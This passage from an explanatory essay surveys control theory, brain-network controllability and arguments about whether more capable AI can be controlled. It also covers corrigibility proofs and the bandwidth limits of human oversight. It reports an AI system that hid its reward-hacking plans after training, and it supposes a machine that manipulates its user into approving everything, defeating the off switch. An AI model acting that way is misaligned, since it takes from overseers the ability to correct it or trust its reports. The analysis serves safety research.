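"Model" means no more than this. The rule *h* can be very crude and give the same response to most states.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, object that Conant and Ashby's proof covers only good regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) also lists simplicity as a condition of the theorem, and compares the theorem with the internal model principle from control engineering. Under that principle, a controller that regulates perfectly against a class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. This is closer to the claim in the title of Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, but few human supervisors aim at perfect regulation. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) goes further and considers Conant and Ashby's premises highly unlikely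 to hold in real settings.

Virgo and colleagues offer a replacement, in which a regulator is good if there is a set of acceptable joint states of regulator and surroundings that the two never leave once they are in it. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently as new readings arrive. The proof covers deterministic systems that move in discrete steps. It applies to a detective who narrows down the suspects, but also to a doorstop, whose single "belief" never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept that such models are trivial, and they reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin by building a model. Because the theorem also covers doorstops, it cannot show that a supervisor must understand a machine to control it. The case for understanding needs other grounds, such as how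 hard the machine is to predict.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, worked out how much a controller can gain from observation. They measure uncertainty about a system in bits, so that a switch equally likely to be at 0 or 1 has one bit. A controller that acts without looking can remove at most some amount of uncertainty, Δ*H*<sub>open</sub>. For a controller that looks first, the limit is

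$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X;C)$$

where *I*(*X*;*C*) is the information it has gathered about the system's state. Each bit of observation allows at most one extra bit of control. The proof treats the system, the controller and their surroundings as one closed whole whose total entropy stays constant, so uncertainty cannot disappear from one part without being accounted for in another.

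In their example, a controller can leave the switch alone or flip it. If it acts blindly, the switch is still equally likely to be at 0 or 1. If it looks first, it can always leave the switch at 0, so one bit of information has removed one bit of uncertainty. If its reading is right only nine times out of ten, the reading carries about 0.53 bits. The switch then ends up at 0 nine times out of ten, and the uncertainty falls by the same 0.53 bits.

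The controller needs information here only because neither action forces both states to the same result. A third action, "set to 0", would work without knowing the current state, which is again why off switches are so useful. Controlling unstable systems takes the most information. If small errors double at every step, the controller must gather at least one bit per step to stop its uncertainty from growing. This minimum is the same however quickly a human controller can gather information.

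The bound is an upper limit, and a controller that uses its information badly may fall short of it. Touchette and Lloyd point out that control also requires more than reducing uncertainty. A stimulator that reliably held its user in the wrong mood would score very well on this measure. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) gives related limits that hold for any stabilising controller without access to future data, including one that learns, so a better learning algorithm does not remove them.

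### Can one region steer a brain?

Gu, Pasqualetti and colleagues (2015) applied Kalman's idea to the brain in *Controllability of structural brain networks*. They scanned eight healthy adults three times each, divided every brain into 234 regions and estimated the number of nerve-fibre connections between each pair. These estimates determined the matrix *A*. They set *B* to represent input to one region at a time, and asked whether that input alone could move the whole brain from any pattern of activity to any other.

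The smallest eigenvalue of the Gramian was above zero but averaged only 2.5 × 10⁻²³, while the largest was always at least 1. Gu and colleagues concluded that a single region could control the brain in theory, but that this would be extremely hard in practice. They also ranked regions by average controllability, which is how well a region can move the brain into many easily reached states, and by modal controllability, which is how well it can move the brain into states that are hard to reach. Of the 30 regions that scored highest for average controllability, 30 per cent belonged to the default mode system, which is most active at rest. Regions that scored highest for modal controllability were common in systems that people use for demanding tasks. Gu and colleagues suggested that this could help explain how the brain switches between mental activities.

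In *Warnings and Caveats in Brain Controllability* (2017, published in *NeuroImage* in 2018), Tu, Rocha and colleagues disputed even the theoretical claim that one region can control the whole network. The standard deviation of the smallest eigenvalue was 4.8 × 10⁻²³, almost twice the mean, so the data could not distinguish it from zero. If the mean was right, control from one region would take an energy of around 10²³ in the model's units. Across four other sets of brain scans, they needed between about 16 and 28 per cent of the regions to control the network. They also shuffled the connections at random and found the same relationship between a region's controllability and the strength of its connections. This casts doubt on the explanation of how the brain switches tasks, because it suggests that the controllability rankings depend little on how a brain is wired.

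Pasqualetti and colleagues replied that such tiny eigenvalues are very hard to compute reliably, and pointed to a different mathematical method for showing that one region is enough. In *Brain Controllability*, Suweis, Tu and colleagues (2019) agreed that the method was promising but objected that nobody had tested it systematically on every region and dataset. They also attributed part of the dispute over random networks to how each team had assigned connection strengths. Their strongest point was that only practical controllability matters for treatment. A linear model is at best an approximation for small disturbances, so the enormous inputs calculated from it would take the brain outside the range where the model applies.

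Later work has mostly supported the critics on single-region control. In *Low-dimensional controllability of brain networks*, Ben Messaoud, Le Du and colleagues (2025) analysed scans from 6,134 people and found that the standard single-region measure failed numerically. They had more success targeting a few broad patterns across the brain instead of the activity of every region. With five patterns or fewer, every region gave a reliable positive value. This control is less detailed, because a brain can match the broad patterns while many individual regions remain far from their targets.

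The rankings have fared little better. Rubinov (2025), in *Unifying equivalences across unsupervised learning, network science, and imaging/network neuroscience*, showed that in the standard formulation, modal controllability carries exactly the same information as the sum of a region's squared connection strengths, and average controllability carries nearly the same information. Ng, Feusner and Hawco (2026), in *Structural and dynamic functional controllability*, tested a theory that modal controllability underlies the ability to solve new problems and average controllability underlies the use of stored knowledge. In 945 healthy adults, the two measures predicted both abilities about equally well, and neither did significantly better than simple connection strength. Ng and colleagues do not rule out that the measures are useful, because within a single region their variation between people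 only partly overlapped.

Clinical researchers still use these rankings, for example in *Metabolic syndrome severity and the energetic cost of brain network transitions*. But *Controlling target brain regions by optimal selection of input nodes* reports limited success in using the theory directly to predict the effects of brain stimulation. It may be more promising to measure responses than to infer them from the wiring. *Quantifying State-Dependent Control Properties of Brain Dynamics from Perturbation Responses* estimates the Gramian from the brain's electrical response to magnetic pulses applied through the scalp.

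The figure of 10²³ offers little reassurance, because it describes the hardest state to reach. In the same calculations, other states took little energy to reach. *Mind Control as a Guide for the Mind* (2016) concludes that one can probably only "guide" a brain, not control all of it. Guidance would be enough for cruder kinds of influence, such as making someone calmer or more eager.

### When both the person and the machine learn

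Researchers disagree about how well linear models describe even a brain at rest. *A complex network perspective on brain disease* (2025) calls the models' assumptions "rather unrealistic". *Habit learning is associated with efficiently controlled network dynamics* (2025) defends the models by citing a comparison in which they predicted brain scans and electrode recordings better than a wide range of nonlinear ones. It adds that nobody had yet made this comparison for multi-unit recordings, which pick up the firing of small groups of cells. Gu and colleagues defend the models more narrowly, arguing that if the linear approximation is controllable, the real system is controllable for small movements around the point where the approximation was made.

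Learning raises a different problem because it changes *A* and *B*. In the two-state example, suppose the supervisor plans for a weight of 0.1, but the machine has since learned to give the person half that weight. The inputs of 10 and −8 still return the person to 0 but move the machine by only 0.5.

The weight might also depend on what the supervisor does. Imagine a machine that has learned to discount sudden swings in what the person wants, so that the weight is

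$$w = \frac{0.1}{1 + |x_2|/10}$$

Near zero this is almost exactly 0.1, and the linear test still finds the system controllable. But pushing the person's state to 10 now moves the machine by 0.5, and pushing it to 100 moves the machine by only 0.91. No input, however large, can move the machine by 1 in two steps. This can happen without the machine resisting anyone, since responding less to brief swings is a sensible way to handle noise.

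In the equations, only the supervisor chooses an input. In practice, the machine and the person also choose their actions, and the person may notice the supervisor's pressure and resist it. The engineer Edwin Chong, quoted by Yampolskiy (2020) in *On Controllability of AI*, describes the control of AI as a problem of "controlling controllers". Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, leaves memory, learning and adaptation to future work.

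A supervisor could try to re-estimate *A* and *B* as the system changes. If Waggoner's result carries over from adaptive interfaces, watching ordinary use will not be enough, and the supervisor will have to test the system with small deliberate changes. If the supervisor can influence only the person, each test is a small experiment on what the person wants.

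## Arguments that a more intelligent system cannot be controlled

Control theory assumes that a supervisor knows at least roughly how a system behaves. Some researchers argue more broadly that people cannot fully control a machine more intelligent than themselves, however it works inside. Their arguments are philosophical and mathematical rather than experimental. They concern a hypothetical superintelligence that is entirely a machine, so they apply only by extension to people with implants or people who rely on AI assistants.

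### Four ways to obey an order

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has made the broadest case, first in 2020 and then in a 2022 journal version. He defines the control problem as how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence, and argues that no advanced system can fully meet the two requirements of safety and control. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He accepts that a simple program, such as one that only plays noughts and crosses, is fully controllable.

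He distinguishes four types of control by how a self-driving car might respond to a passenger who wants it to stop:

| Type of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, such as the hard shoulder |
| Aligned | Infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and pulls in at the next rest stop |
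| Delegated | Waits for no order, and stops at a gym because it judges that the passenger would benefit from a workout |

Yampolskiy uses a paradox to argue against explicit control. Suppose someone gives an AI the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order. He compares this to Kurt Gödel's proof that some true mathematical statements are unprovable, which also relies on a statement that refers to itself.

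The paradox shows that no system can obey every order that can be put into words. But the same argument applies to a soldier or an estate agent, and nobody concludes from it that a seller cannot control her agent. An AI could reply that the order "Disobey!" makes no sense and go on obeying all the others, and its user would lose nothing they needed. Designers can also restrict the orders a machine accepts. A stop button, for example, cannot transmit the order "Disobey!" Useful control requires the machine to follow the consistent orders that matter, above all the order to stop, and the paradox has no bearing on whether it will.

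The car example is a better argument against explicit control than the paradox, because a car that follows an order to stop exactly, even on a motorway, may kill its passenger.

### Protected or respected

Under delegated control, a machine acts on its own view of what is good for people, which takes control away from them. Yampolskiy argues that this holds even if the machine acts on what they would want if they were wiser. He regards implicit and aligned control as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control. He concludes that "Humanity is either protected or respected, but not both," because people in charge of an AI can give it foolish or malicious orders, and an AI that overrules such orders is itself in charge.

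Part of this argument is true by definition, because a system cannot both carry out every order and refuse harmful ones. The same is true of a pharmacist who refuses to fill a dangerous prescription. But safety and control conflict only when an order is unsafe, and even then the person giving the order may lose little. The car under implicit control is far safer than the one under explicit control, and the passenger loses perhaps a minute. Yampolskiy also equates more autonomy with less safety, which is too strong, since an automatic emergency brake acts without an order and makes a car safer.

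His conclusion is weaker than the claim that advanced AI cannot be controlled at all. He accepts that, with some balance between control and autonomy, an AI could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk. The abstract of the journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise claims only that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled". He nevertheless rejects even limited risk, because he thinks partial safety is worthless when human extinction is possible.

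Much of the disagreement is about that standard. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the premises behind arguments guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argued that control would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a century or more, with no second chance after a failure. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that people would develop AI gradually and find countermeasures as they went. For example, a personal AI assistant would block other AIs' attempts to manipulate its user, much like a spam filter. Koçak and colleagues found that both men consider extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but differ on how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

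Small risks add up, as Yampolskiy fears. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 per cent every year, the chance of avoiding one for a century would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. But if people learned enough to halve the risk each year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for ever would be about 98 per cent. Lasting safety therefore requires the risk to fall quickly enough, but it does not require perfection. Yampolskiy quotes a 2006 post in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky says that a proof of impossibility might have to show that no AI could modify itself many times while keeping the total probability of failure low. The argument from the four types of control does not show this.

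### A harm-checker that would solve the halting problem

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) offers a proof that starts from Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt or run for ever. If a perfect halting-checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about that program, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

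The proof about harm goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a perfect harm-checker exists. For any program *R* and input *D*, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running *R* on *D* would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. *T* runs in isolation, so it cannot hurt anyone.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* and then does something that harms people.
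4. If *T* halts, HaltHarm goes on to do the harm. If *T* runs for ever, HaltHarm never gets that far. In symbols,

$$\text{Harm}(\text{HaltHarm},(T,I)) = \text{true} \iff T \text{ halts on } I$$

5. The harm-checker's verdict on HaltHarm therefore reveals whether *T* halts. Since this works for every *T* and *I*, the harm-checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So no perfect harm-checker exists.

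Alfonseca and colleagues extend this to superintelligence by assuming that the machine could run any program a computer can run, on input as complex as the state of the world. They define containment as a strategy that stops the machine from acting when it would do harm and otherwise lets it act. They conclude that no algorithm can provide containment, because it would need the perfect harm-checker.

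The proof about harm is sound, but wider claims based on it should be treated with care. In the 2016 preprint, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues called containment impossible. In the 2021 version, they wrote "total containment" instead and added that the best case in practice is a checker with an arbitrarily small error rate. The headline of the accompanying Max Planck Society press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, was much broader than the theorem supports, although the text explained that the result concerns a single algorithm for all cases.

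### What the proof leaves open

One reply is that nobody needs to check every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, engineers need to check only one particular program, which they can design to be easy to check. *design implement and verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the impossibility argument "proves too much". The argument follows from Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial property of what they do. Adding two numbers is such a property, yet people build reliable calculators.

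Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They argue that a machine able to help with epidemics or climate change would be too general to be limited to the restricted kinds of program that engineers can verify. CSER answers that a machine able to run any program need not run arbitrary ones, and that its designers could prevent it from doing so. CSER's argument is stronger. A computer whose only output is a small lamp could run any program, and it would still be easy to prove that it never moves a robotic arm. But a useful superintelligence would need more outputs than a lamp, and CSER concedes that complex programs may be very hard to predict in practice.

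The theorem also allows a cautious checker that, for example, lets a program run only if it finds a proof of safety within an hour. This checker always finishes and, if its definition of harm is right, never passes a harmful program. However, it blocks some harmless programs, which makes it less useful, and for a system as complex as a superintelligence, it might block nearly everything.

A guard can sometimes prevent harm without predicting it. With HaltHarm, the guard can let *T* run and step in only if the program reaches the harmful instruction. Harmful actions are harder to recognise outside a proof. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying what AI agents do, finds that monitoring during use is the most mature approach and the only one whose use has been demonstrated in real products. The guarantees from monitoring cover only one step or a few steps ahead.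 In one study of AI agents that carry out transactions, blocking most of the unsafe actions did not reliably lead to the task being completed safely.

A proof about one program also does not stop people from building another. Yampolskiy quotes an argument by D. Juliano that someone could copy a verified AI, remove its safeguards and distribute the result. Preventing that would require restraining people.

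### Systems that rewrite themselves

Designers might build a large system entirely from verified pieces. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) shows that a finite set of models and operations proven to have some property can be combined into infinitely many AI systems that are also guaranteed to have it.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that verifying a fixed, finite system at one moment is possible in principle, though it may be hopeless in practice because even a 300-bit memory has about 10⁹⁰ possible states. His main objection is that if a system can rewrite itself, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a certified property will survive the next rewrite. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the rewriting process. He argues that a second AI would not help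 as an inspector, because any inspector able to audit a general intelligence would be one itself and would need its own inspector. He concludes that lasting safety can be certified only for a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving.

Like the argument about harm-checkers, this result covers every possible case, including rewrites that no sensible designer would permit. A designer could allow only rewrites that come with a proof that the property still holds. Gumbau Mezquita lists this method among those that sacrifice generality, speed or exactness, and it would block some safe rewrites that are hard to prove safe. A designer would need to know how much capability the system would lose as a result, and the theorem does not establish that.

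Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI (artificial general intelligence) at once. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, although it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume that it is safe, and it is an AGI if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. In the simplest version of the proof, system *A* judges whether programs are certain to stop. Someone writes a program that runs *A* on its own code, then runs for ever if *A* answers that the program will stop, and otherwise stops at once. A safe *A* cannot give that answer, because it would be false. The program therefore stops, and anyone who trusts *A* can prove this in a few lines, but *A* cannot give the correct answer, so it is not an AGI.

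The practical loss is small. The user of such an assistant would not get an answer to a question designed to defeat it, but could get one from a different system. Panigrahy and Sharan themselves say that looser definitions of safety and trust may work well enough in practice.

### The case that control is achievable

Yampolskiy collects the views of more hopeful researchers, mostly from 2016 to 2019. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter thought that people have one key advantage over a more intelligent machine because they choose its goals. Paul Christiano argued that the lack of a solution so far is weak evidence of impossibility. In his experience, a cleanly stated algorithmic problem is usually either solved or proved impossible within about ten years. Tobias Baumann put the chance of getting AI to do what its operators intend at about 80 per cent, partly because only one approach has to work.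 Yampolskiy rightly objects that these are opinions rather than proofs, but the impossibility proofs do not cover systems designed to be controllable.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has a more specific proposal, to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and have to learn it. The off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, shows why uncertainty might help. Suppose that a machine is considering an action with a 90 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 10 per cent chance of costing the user 20. Acting at once is worth an average of

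$$0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 20 = 7$$

If the machine waits, and the user always allows the good action and stops the bad one, the average is 9. A machine that acts in the user's interests therefore does better by leaving the off switch alone. This incentive disappears if the machine is already certain and weakens if the user makes mistakes. If the user judges correctly with probability *q*, waiting is worth 11*q* − 2, which is more than 7 only when *q* is above about 82 per cent.

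In passages Yampolskiy quotes, Russell also notes that machines could learn from a vast record of human behaviour, and that companies have a commercial reason to get this right. If a badly designed household robot cooked the family cat, its makers would soon be out of business. He considers the safety problem "feasible but not easy". The commercial argument works best for failures that customers can see, and they may not notice a gradual change in what they want.

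*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves, under stated assumptions, that a machine could accept correction and shutdown. The design has five goals, in order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The machine maximises a weighted sum of these goals, with safety weights large enough to outweigh any gain on the task. In an example with only the first and last goals, deferring scores +1, acting without permission scores −1, and the task is worth between −10 and 10. If deference has a weight of 11 and the task a weight of 1, acting without permission loses 22 and gains at most 20, so the machine always defers. Unlike Russell's incentive, this incentive to defer does not depend on the user having good judgement.

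A machine that always waits is not necessarily beneficial, because the user may approve something harmful. Nayebi's guarantee of benefit therefore also assumes that the user will switch the machine off whenever its action would make things worse on average. If the machine has learned its goals only approximately, the proof puts an upper limit on the chance of failure but does not rule it out. Nayebi thinks the main remaining challenge is teaching a real system these goals accurately, which he calls an ordinary machine-learning problem. Researchers have a mixed record on that problem. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities that Russell helped to plan, describes an AI system that looked for flaws in how its programming work was scored. When its developer trained it not to plan this, it learned to hide its plans.

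### Cheaper proofs and the problem of stating what is safe

AI systems now write long, machine-checked proofs of major theorems. This weakens the objection that people can formally verify only small or highly restricted programs. Engineers may soon be able to ask an AI for a proof about a much larger system. They would not have to trust that AI, because a small, well-tested program can check each step. Turing's result still holds, but it does not rule out proofs about particular programs.

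A proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. Mathematicians can usually agree on what a theorem states, but "this assistant does not harm its user" has no agreed formal version. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) points out that a guarantee holds only relative to a written specification, which people easily get wrong, and a model of the system. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* finds that when AI translates ordinary language into formal language, the result is usually well formed but often wrong in meaning, so a proof based on it can give false assurance.

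For example, a user might tell an assistant not to send any message until she has approved it. A translator could write this in temporal logic, which describes the order of events, as

$$(\neg\,\text{send})\ \mathsf{W}\ \text{approve}$$

This means that the assistant sends nothing until an approval occurs. It looks right, but after the first approval the assistant may send anything it likes. The user meant that every message *m* needs its own approval:

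$$\forall m:\ (\neg\,\text{send}(m))\ \mathsf{W}\ \text{approve}(m)$$

A proof checker would accept a valid proof of either formula. Only someone who knows what the user meant can tell that the first is wrong.

Approval of messages is easier to define than a person's interests. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that human preferences change, depend on context and sometimes contradict each other, which makes it hard to align an AI with even one person. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes how to prove limits on the actions an AI can take, but its method does not cover truthfulness or manipulation, because these depend on what the AI's output means. Engineers could probably prove that a brain stimulator's software never requests more than a set current, but they would have much more trouble proving that it never leaves its user with wants that the user would disown.

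*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) observes that even a correct proof gives nobody physical control until someone builds it into a working system. The paper considers the possibility that every sufficiently complex system has a critical flaw that a superintelligence would find. In that case, control would ultimately fail, and safety would depend on the machine's goals. The paper also notes that a machine could get around physical limits by manipulating people.

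### When part of the system is a person

People cannot be formally verified either. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a person with paper, a pencil and a rubber is in effect a universal computer. On their assumptions, no algorithm could predict in every case whether a person following written instructions would do harm. In an interview with Yuan (2021), Alfonseca doubted that people could fully control even a machine of human intelligence, and asked whether it is possible to control a human being in all circumstances. It is not, but societies still prevent a great deal of harm with locks, contracts, inspections and courts, although these often fail in individual cases.

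*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, a teacher can be in control of a class without being able to determine what each pupil does. Control in this sense comes in degrees, and the impossibility proofs do not rule it out. If Chin and colleagues are right that far less capable AI can already take some of it away, it is also easier to lose than the arguments about superintelligence suggest.

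*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, points out that licensing, liability and sanctions all presume a state able to compel obedience, and that a superintelligence might evade such a state. Courts can restrain people partly because no individual is far more capable than everyone else together, so their success with people may not carry over to a superintelligence. A person with a powerful enough augmentation might also be harder for courts to restrain.

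Verification can still help with a coupled system, but only on the machine's side. A guarantee built from verified parts does not extend to a person, who is an unverified part. If only systems that stop changing can keep their certificates, neither a person nor a decoder that can change without limit will qualify. A manufacturer could let the decoder learn but pass its commands through a fixed limiter, and prove that the limits hold whatever the decoder has learned. *Position (2026)*, a paper arguing that AI needs to be controllable as well as aligned, raises the question of who should have the authority to override a system. When the system includes an implant, whoever holds that authority also has some power over the patient.

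Yampolskiy's four types of control also assume that the order originates with the passenger. If the car could make its passenger want to exercise, it could wait for the order to drive to the gym and then obey it exactly. An observer would see explicit control, although the car had chosen the destination.

The off-switch game has a similar weakness. In the example, waiting was worth 9 because the user stopped the bad action. If the machine has made the user inclined to approve everything, waiting is worth

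$$0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 20 = 7$$

which is exactly what the machine would achieve by acting without permission. It could defer every time and leave the switch in perfect order, but the user's approval would no longer protect anyone. No implant has been shown to influence a healthy person in this way. An assistant needs no implant to try, because it can work through ordinary conversation.

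## Whether the human part becomes a bottleneck

Some people who fear losing control of AI would rather join with it than restrain it from outside. They hope that a fast enough link between brain and machine would keep people involved in decisions that AI would otherwise make without them. Nobody has built such a link. The evidence about it comes from measurements of unaided people, a few results from patients and wearable devices, and a lot of calculation.

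### The proposal to merge

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes Musk's 2018 description of Neuralink's long-term purpose as "a high-bandwidth interface to the brain" that would let people be "symbiotic with AI". Bandwidth is the amount of information a channel can carry each second. "You just can't communicate through your fingers," Musk said. "It's just too slow."

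In Silicon Valley, "the Merge" means the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one, Vance explains in *The Merge*. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that a merge was probably the best case for humanity. OpenAI is co-funding a start-up called Merge Labs, which had an expected valuation of $850 million, according to the Centre for Future Generations. Vance's example of the Merge is Noland Arbaugh, who in January 2024 became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. Vance calls him the closest thing we have to a cyborg, but the implant only reads signals from his motor cortex so that he can move a cursor, which he previously did with a stick held in his mouth. If he consults a chatbot, he still reads its answer on a screen, as everyone else does.

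The most recent version of the proposal is *Phase Lock* (Pugnet, 2026), a manifesto from October. It argues that people are trying to steer ever more capable machines with keyboards, screens and clicks, and calls this "the bandwidth problem". Pugnet contrasts "alignment-by-control", which constrains a machine from outside, with "alignment-by-integration", which couples human values and intentions to it directly. Pugnet argues that control may hold for a few years but "only integration will last", and that people have limited time to set the terms before AI becomes too powerful to steer.

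Pugnet wants BCIs to supply a blueprint for an aligned AI, provide brain data from which AI can learn what people want, and widen the channel between mind and machine. Only the wider channel would keep a person involved. An AI that had learned human values from brain recordings might well be safer, but it could act without consulting anyone.

A faster channel also leaves part of the control problem unsolved. Yampolskiy quotes a definition by the economist Joshua Gans, under which the problem arises when the AI and the person have different interests, the AI is more powerful, and it wants more resources than the person and anyone no stronger than the person have. More bandwidth might narrow the gap in power, but it would not by itself give the AI and the person the same interests.

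### The arithmetic of removing the person

Yampolskiy replies to the merger proposal that the brain would become the slow part of the hybrid, and that someone or something would then remove it, openly or in effect. Suppose that a task takes 100 seconds. The person needs 10 of them to read, think and approve, and the machine needs the other 90. If the machine becomes *s* times faster and the person stays the same, the total is

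$$T = 10 + \frac{90}{s}$$

| Machine speed-up | Time with the person | Time without the person | Gain from removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 s | 90 s | 1.1 times faster |
| 10 times | 19 s | 9 s | 2.1 times faster |
| 100 times | 10.9 s | 0.9 s | 12 times faster |
| 1,000 times | 10.09 s | 0.09 s | 112 times faster |

Suppose a person accounts for a tenth of the time a task takes and a machine accounts for the rest. Removing the person would save only that tenth, so an employer might not bother. Once the machine is 100 times faster, the person accounts for 92 per cent of the time the task takes, even though they work as well as before.

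A better interface would shorten only some of the person's 10 seconds. If the person spends 6 seconds reading and typing and 4 deciding, a perfect interface would cut the total from 10.9 seconds to 4.9, but the system would still run more than five times faster without the person.

These figures cover only time, and a person may be worth waiting for. In an hour, the machine that is 100 times faster can finish 4,000 tasks alone or about 330 with the person. Suppose each task earns £1, the machine makes a mistake in 1 per cent of them, and the person catches every mistake. The pair then earn £330 an hour, whatever a mistake costs. The machine alone earns £2,000 an hour if a mistake costs £50, but loses £2,000 an hour if a mistake costs £150. The person is worth keeping once a mistake costs the company more than about £92. If somebody else bears the cost, the company has no financial reason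 to wait.

Spending more money can also recover some of the lost time. Twelve people, each with a copy of the machine, would together complete almost 4,000 tasks an hour. This does not help when each task depends on the result of the last, or when a rival will act first, as in share trading. The pressure to remove people is probably greatest in that kind of work.

Removing the human in effect is harder to spot than removing them openly. An employer might keep the approval step but allow one second for it instead of ten, which would bring the total down to 1.9 seconds. The person would still press the button and might still take the blame, but would not have time to understand what they were approving. In a brain implant with shared control, a designer could get a similar result by giving the machine's command more weight, so that the device waits less for its user.

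### Ten bits a second

How quickly could a person decide if nothing slowed them down? Zheng and Meister estimate that people take in, think about and act on information at about 10 bits a second. They count only differences that matter to the task. An expert typist manages 120 words a minute, or 2 a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit:

$$2\ \tfrac{\text{words}}{\text{s}} \times 5\ \tfrac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \tfrac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \tfrac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}}$$

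The force of each keystroke adds no information, because it doesn't change the text. Most people type more slowly than this typist. Zimmer (2024), reporting on the research for the New York Times, cites a study of 168,000 volunteers who averaged 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits a second.

Finger speed does not seem to be the main limit. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so a champion who studies one for 5.5 seconds takes in 65 bits, or 11.8 bits a second. A record-holder at memorising shuffled cards reached 17.7 bits a second, and professional players of StarCraft, a fast computer game, work at about 10.

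The figure is rough. Zheng and Meister's table also lists 39 bits a second for speech in 17 languages and 28 to 45 for reading, so the true rate for some activities may be four or five times higher. The senses still collect far more than that. The colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected, in Zimmer's report, that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble. With those included, the rate would be vastly higher. But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Paradromics, which makes BCIs and so has a commercial interest in the answer, argues that complex action depends on constant feedback between sensing and moving, and that this feedback is part of conscious experience. Both objections are good reasons to want a fast interface for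 a prosthetic arm, but they matter less for supervising an AI, which depends on deliberate choices.

All of these measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so they cannot rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the head that an implant might tap. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) raises this difficulty, which is more relevant to the merger proposal. Jiang regards it as an open empirical question but gives a reason to doubt that the stream is orders of magnitude faster. Mammals' brains grew several thousandfold in volume over evolution, while the frequencies of their main rhythms barely changed. One explanation is that the brain has to keep time with muscles, which work at much the same speed in all mammals.

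Zheng and Meister think Musk's feeling of having far more to say than he can express is an illusion. A person could think any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, so it feels as though they could think them all at once. But thoughts come one at a time, and even chess grandmasters consider moves in sequence. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, and suggest he could use a telephone instead. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit on conscious thought.

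### What an implant could speed up

The brain interfaces measured so far have mostly been slower than the hands and voices they replace. Zheng and Meister cite a 2021 implant that decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits a second. A 2023 speech implant reached 62 words a minute, which is about 5 bits a second by the same calculation, without accounting for errors. Both implants were for patients, who may benefit greatly from such speeds, but a healthy person could communicate faster by talking.

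The gap was wider in a cursor test of a consumer-style device that needs no surgery. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports 4.8 to 6.4 bits a second for an ordinary mouse and 0.3 to 0.5 for the BCI. Implants get clearer signals, so this result is weak evidence of how fast a cursor implant could be.

Better hardware will presumably close some of this gap. Jiang expects real gains from more electrodes, since richer recordings reduce errors and let software finish a word or a movement from fewer signals. But Jiang distinguishes how much brain activity an interface records from how much of it software can interpret and how much of the result the user has chosen to express. A thousand times as many electrodes would increase how much is recorded without making the user form intentions a thousand times faster.

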